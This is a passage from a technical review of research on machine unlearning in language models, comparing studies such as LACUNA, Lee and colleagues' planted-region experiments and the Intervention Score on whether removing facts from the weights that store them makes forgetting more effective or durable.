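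A possible explanation comes from the toy network, where changing w4 from 0 to −1, the same edit to h4 as before, hides the planted fact just as well as resetting w1. An MLP block's output is also the sum of its neurons' contributions, so changes to other neurons that are active on the same prompts can cancel what the planted neurons add.

Lee and colleagues suggest that localized unlearning may fail because no single region is uniquely responsible for the knowledge. Their models are an odd basis for that claim, because the experiment made one region responsible. The result instead supports the conclusion that a model can stop giving an answer without any change to the weights where it learned that answer.

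They also tested three existing localization methods after training all the weights on all the questions. Under NPO, choosing neurons at random gave a better balance than any of the three in both models. One of the three was the activation-size method, which Chang and colleagues had shown to find planted neurons much more often than chance. So a method can have some success at localization without helping to choose what to train.

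### How precisely unlearning methods hit the planted weights

*LACUNA* tests whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the information. Boglioni and colleagues planted details such as email addresses and phone numbers for 1,200 invented people in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the individual weights in almost the whole network. The models were to forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three, so the information to forget and the information to keep were in separate weights. The training also included ordinary text, which updated all the weights and preserved the models' general abilities.

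Boglioni and colleagues define *localization precision* as the probability that a random weight from the planted set to be forgotten has a higher change score than a random weight outside it. The simplest score is the size of the change. A precision of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the toy network with the fact planted in w1, resetting w1 gives a precision of 1. Unlearning through w4 gives 0.25, because w1 changes less than w4 and ties with w2, and a tie counts as half. They calculated several versions of the score, some of which account for the direction of the change, and gave each method its best result.

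They compared three existing methods with an "oracle" that is given the location of the planted weights and trains only those. AlphaEdit is related to ROME and edits a fixed range of layers, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to train, and SimNPO is a variant of NPO that does not localize. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model. Accuracy is the percentage of answer tokens that the model still gets right.

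| Method | Localization precision | Accuracy on people to forget (lower is better) | Accuracy on people to remember (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

The oracle's precision is high by design, but it falls short of 1, presumably because training left some of the permitted weights almost unchanged. The other scores show that a method can suppress most of the information while selecting the weights that hold it hardly more often than other weights.

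The test disadvantages methods that choose whole modules. The planted weights are scattered evenly, so about 15% of the weights in every eligible module belong to the people to be forgotten, and no module is a better choice than another. Boglioni and colleagues also ran a fairer test, measuring precision within the modules that AlphaEdit and MemFlex edited, and found no improvement.

They then trained the unlearned models on other personal data and checked whether the forgotten details came back. The oracle's models leaked the fewest people's email addresses, SimNPO's leaked more, and AlphaEdit's and MemFlex's leaked many. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise unlearning erases information while imprecise unlearning only hides it.

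The results for other kinds of data weaken that conclusion. SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, despite a precision of at most 0.516. The larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex, which had a precision of 0.500. Therefore, forgetting can survive this test, which its designers call straightforward, even when the training mostly missed the planted weights.

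The email result also has more than one possible cause. The oracle used a different training objective from SimNPO and changed far fewer weights, so the location of those weights may not explain its advantage. The missing control is a run with the oracle's objective on an equally large random set of weights, like the one Lee and colleagues used. Changing fewer weights could also explain why the oracle had smaller side effects, as it seemed to in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. When the larger model unlearned email addresses, its general-knowledge score on MMLU fell by 28.8 points with SimNPO but only 1.5 with the oracle.

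### Choosing weights by the predicted effect of training

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, separate finding a fact from deciding where to remove it. They planted each synthetic fact in Qwen2.5-7B through either part of the original network (the "backbone") or a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that modifies the network's existing matrices. A localization score then identified which of the two held each fact, with an AUROC of 0.981. AUROC is the same kind of measure as localization precision, so chance is again 0.5.

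Using NPO and about 6 million trainable weights for each method, unlearning through LoRA worked better than unlearning through the backbone for 35 of 36 targets. The better place to train was where the fact was stored for only 17 of the 36, about what chance would produce.

The experiment seems to have used matched pairs, with half of the facts in each set of weights. If so, every fact stored in the backbone was easier to remove through LoRA, and the one fact that was easier to remove through the backbone was stored in LoRA. The rule "train where the fact is" would then have failed badly, but the experiment compared only two options, and LoRA may be easier to train under these settings. The comparison by Lee and colleagues is better evidence about location because its two regions contained the same kind of weights.

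Qian and colleagues propose choosing weights by what training them would do. Their *Intervention Score* starts from the update that the unlearning objective would make to each group of weights, and uses gradients to predict how that update would affect four sets of test examples:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting, R is the predicted damage to information the model should retain, and P is the predicted damage to other behaviour that needs protection. N is the predicted change on neutral examples, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If group A has F = 0.6, R = 0.1, P = 0.2 and N = 0.5, its score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Group B has less predicted forgetting, with F = 0.4, R = 0.1, P = 0 and N = 0.1, but its score is 0.3/0.1 = 3. The method would train group B first because its effect is more selective.

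The score depends on slopes at the start of training, so, like attribution patching, it is less reliable when the true effect is curved. Qian and colleagues partly address this by reconsidering the selection late in training. On questions about invented authors, the full method beat ten other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons, but it beat random selection by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. Selecting the weights most associated with storage did worse than selecting at random.

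On the *LACUNA* models the methods ranked differently, and random selection was among the worst. This does not show that the other methods found the planted weights, because Qian and colleagues selected whole neurons, and every neuron contains nearly the same share of planted weights. The neurons those methods selected must have been better to train for some other reason.

The best choice also depended on the training objective. A method based on causal effects ranked first of ten on the *LACUNA* models with NPO but eighth with SimNPO, although the information was in the same weights both times. The Intervention Score takes the objective into account, but it was not reliably best either. With a third objective, all eight rival methods were better at making models forget birth cities. A list of weights to train therefore needs to specify the training objective, even though where a fact is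 stored does not depend on how someone later tries to remove it.

### Whether Lee and LACUNA conflict

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from training the true region, while Boglioni and colleagues credit that region with more durable forgetting, though the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Balance between forgetting and retention | The same balance, and whether the information returns after further training |
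| Unit | Outgoing weight vectors of MLP neurons | Single weights in almost the whole network |
| Share used for the information to forget | 10% of the vectors | 15% of the eligible weights (5% for each of three groups) |
| Information to retain | Learned by all the weights, including the planted region | Planted in separate weights |
| Alternative to the true location | Equally large random region, same objective | Other methods with their own objectives |

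The results on the balance between forgetting and retention largely agree with Lee and colleagues' finding that unlearning can work through other weights. SimNPO came close to the oracle on this balance, even though its precision was barely above chance. For driver's licence numbers in the smaller model, SimNPO reduced accuracy on the people to forget to 0.9%, compared with 0.1% for the oracle, and both kept 100% accuracy on the people to remember.

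Lee and colleagues did not test durability. In the toy network, resetting w1 and changing w4 to −1 produce identical answers. But if later training on something else moves w4 to −0.4, the Eiffel Tower's margin becomes 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the network answers "Paris" again without being retrained on the fact. Resetting w1 leaves no fact for later training to uncover. Two edits can therefore score the same on Lee and colleagues' measure but differ on the measure that favoured the oracle.

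*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives better evidence that removing information from its true location can last. It describes a training method that confines knowledge of a subject to chosen weights, which developers can then delete. After the deletion, the model needed 350 steps of retraining to regain the knowledge, as many as a model whose training data had been strictly filtered to exclude the subject. A model unlearned with RMU regained it within 50 steps. But besides locating the knowledge, the method trains the rest of the network to work without the chosen weights.

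It could also matter whether the information to forget is stored separately from the information to retain. In Lee and colleagues' models, both the planted region and the random region had already taken part in learning the questions to retain, so neither was an obviously safer place to train. But the *LACUNA* oracle could avoid the weights planted with the details of the people to remember.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested the effect of separation. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles, but varied how strongly the training separated biology from other subjects. They then applied three unlearning methods without giving them the location of the biology knowledge. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the best separation lost about a quarter as much other knowledge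 as the least separated model under two of the methods. Under the third, they lost about three-quarters as much, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, the result suggests that a model's organization can reduce the damage unlearning does to other knowledge, even when the method does no localizing.

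There is less evidence on the effects of the unit and the share of weights. Boglioni and colleagues found that models memorized about equally well when facts were planted in whole heads and neurons, but did not report unlearning results for those models. Lee and colleagues tried a smaller share and single weights with one existing localization method, which still had no clear advantage over random selection, but did not repeat the planted experiment under those conditions. Running Lee and colleagues' equal-sized comparison on the *LACUNA* models, with one objective and a test of durability, would settle most of the disagreement. On present evidence, unlearning does not need to target the true location to balance forgetting and retention well. It is uncertain whether targeting that location makes forgetting more durable, because *LACUNA* changed the location, the objective and the number of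 trained weights together.

### Whether planted facts resemble naturally learned ones

Planting forces a model to store information in weights that training might not otherwise have used. Lee and colleagues chose a region of 10% of the weights because training it worked about as well as training all of them, which they hoped would make the result more natural. In *LACUNA*, the models memorized fewer details when training could change only the chosen weights than when it could change all of them, and too few to be usable when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights.

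Chang and colleagues found that their five methods ranked in broadly the same order on planted sentences as on passages the models had memorized naturally, with learned masks ahead in both tests. This suggests that planted sentences are useful for comparing localization methods. It is weaker evidence that models store the two kinds of text alike, because a mask trained to find neurons that matter together could do well on both even if they were stored differently.

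Natural memories may be harder to isolate. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in a controlled experiment that when a model memorizes text that reads like ordinary language, the memory becomes entangled with the model's general language ability and is then difficult to remove. They propose separating the two during training instead, by giving each repeated text its own set of neurons. If natural facts are entangled in this way, the *LACUNA* oracle shows what unlearning could achieve in an unusually well-organized model.

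How a fact is taught also affects how the model uses it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model applied the facts in related tasks, whether it maintained them when challenged, and whether its internal activations for them resembled those for true statements. Fine-tuning on 40,000 varied documents often made the false facts resemble ordinary knowledge on all three tests. AlphaEdit did poorly, often changing one consequence of a fact but not others. Even fine-tuning left detectable differences from true statements when the false fact contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.

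By this standard, *LACUNA*'s facts about invented people are more realistic than a single sentence repeated until the model memorizes it, because they appear in articles, forum posts, reviews and questions. But Slocum and colleagues did not confine their facts to chosen weights. A planted fact could pass all their tests and still be stored where ordinary training would not have put it.

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) describes a way to study newly learned facts without forcing them into arbitrarily chosen weights. The experimenter fine-tunes a model normally, then runs the original model with some of its components swapped for their fine-tuned versions. The swap can be limited to certain token positions, for example to the later MLP blocks at the last token. If the model then produces the new fact, the changes in those components are sufficient for it in that setting. But the experimenter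 can't be as certain of the fact's location as if they had planted it, because another set of components might also be sufficient.

Lee and colleagues knew exactly where the planted facts were, but training there gave no better balance. This counts against the idea that training is more effective in a region merely because the model learned the fact there. The result may not extend to natural facts, because the planted regions were random and a natural location might not be. The fact-lookup blocks that Guo and colleagues trained with some success appear to have a particular role in recall, but a random 10% of neurons has none. Regions that perform a particular step in recalling a fact could therefore still have an advantage.
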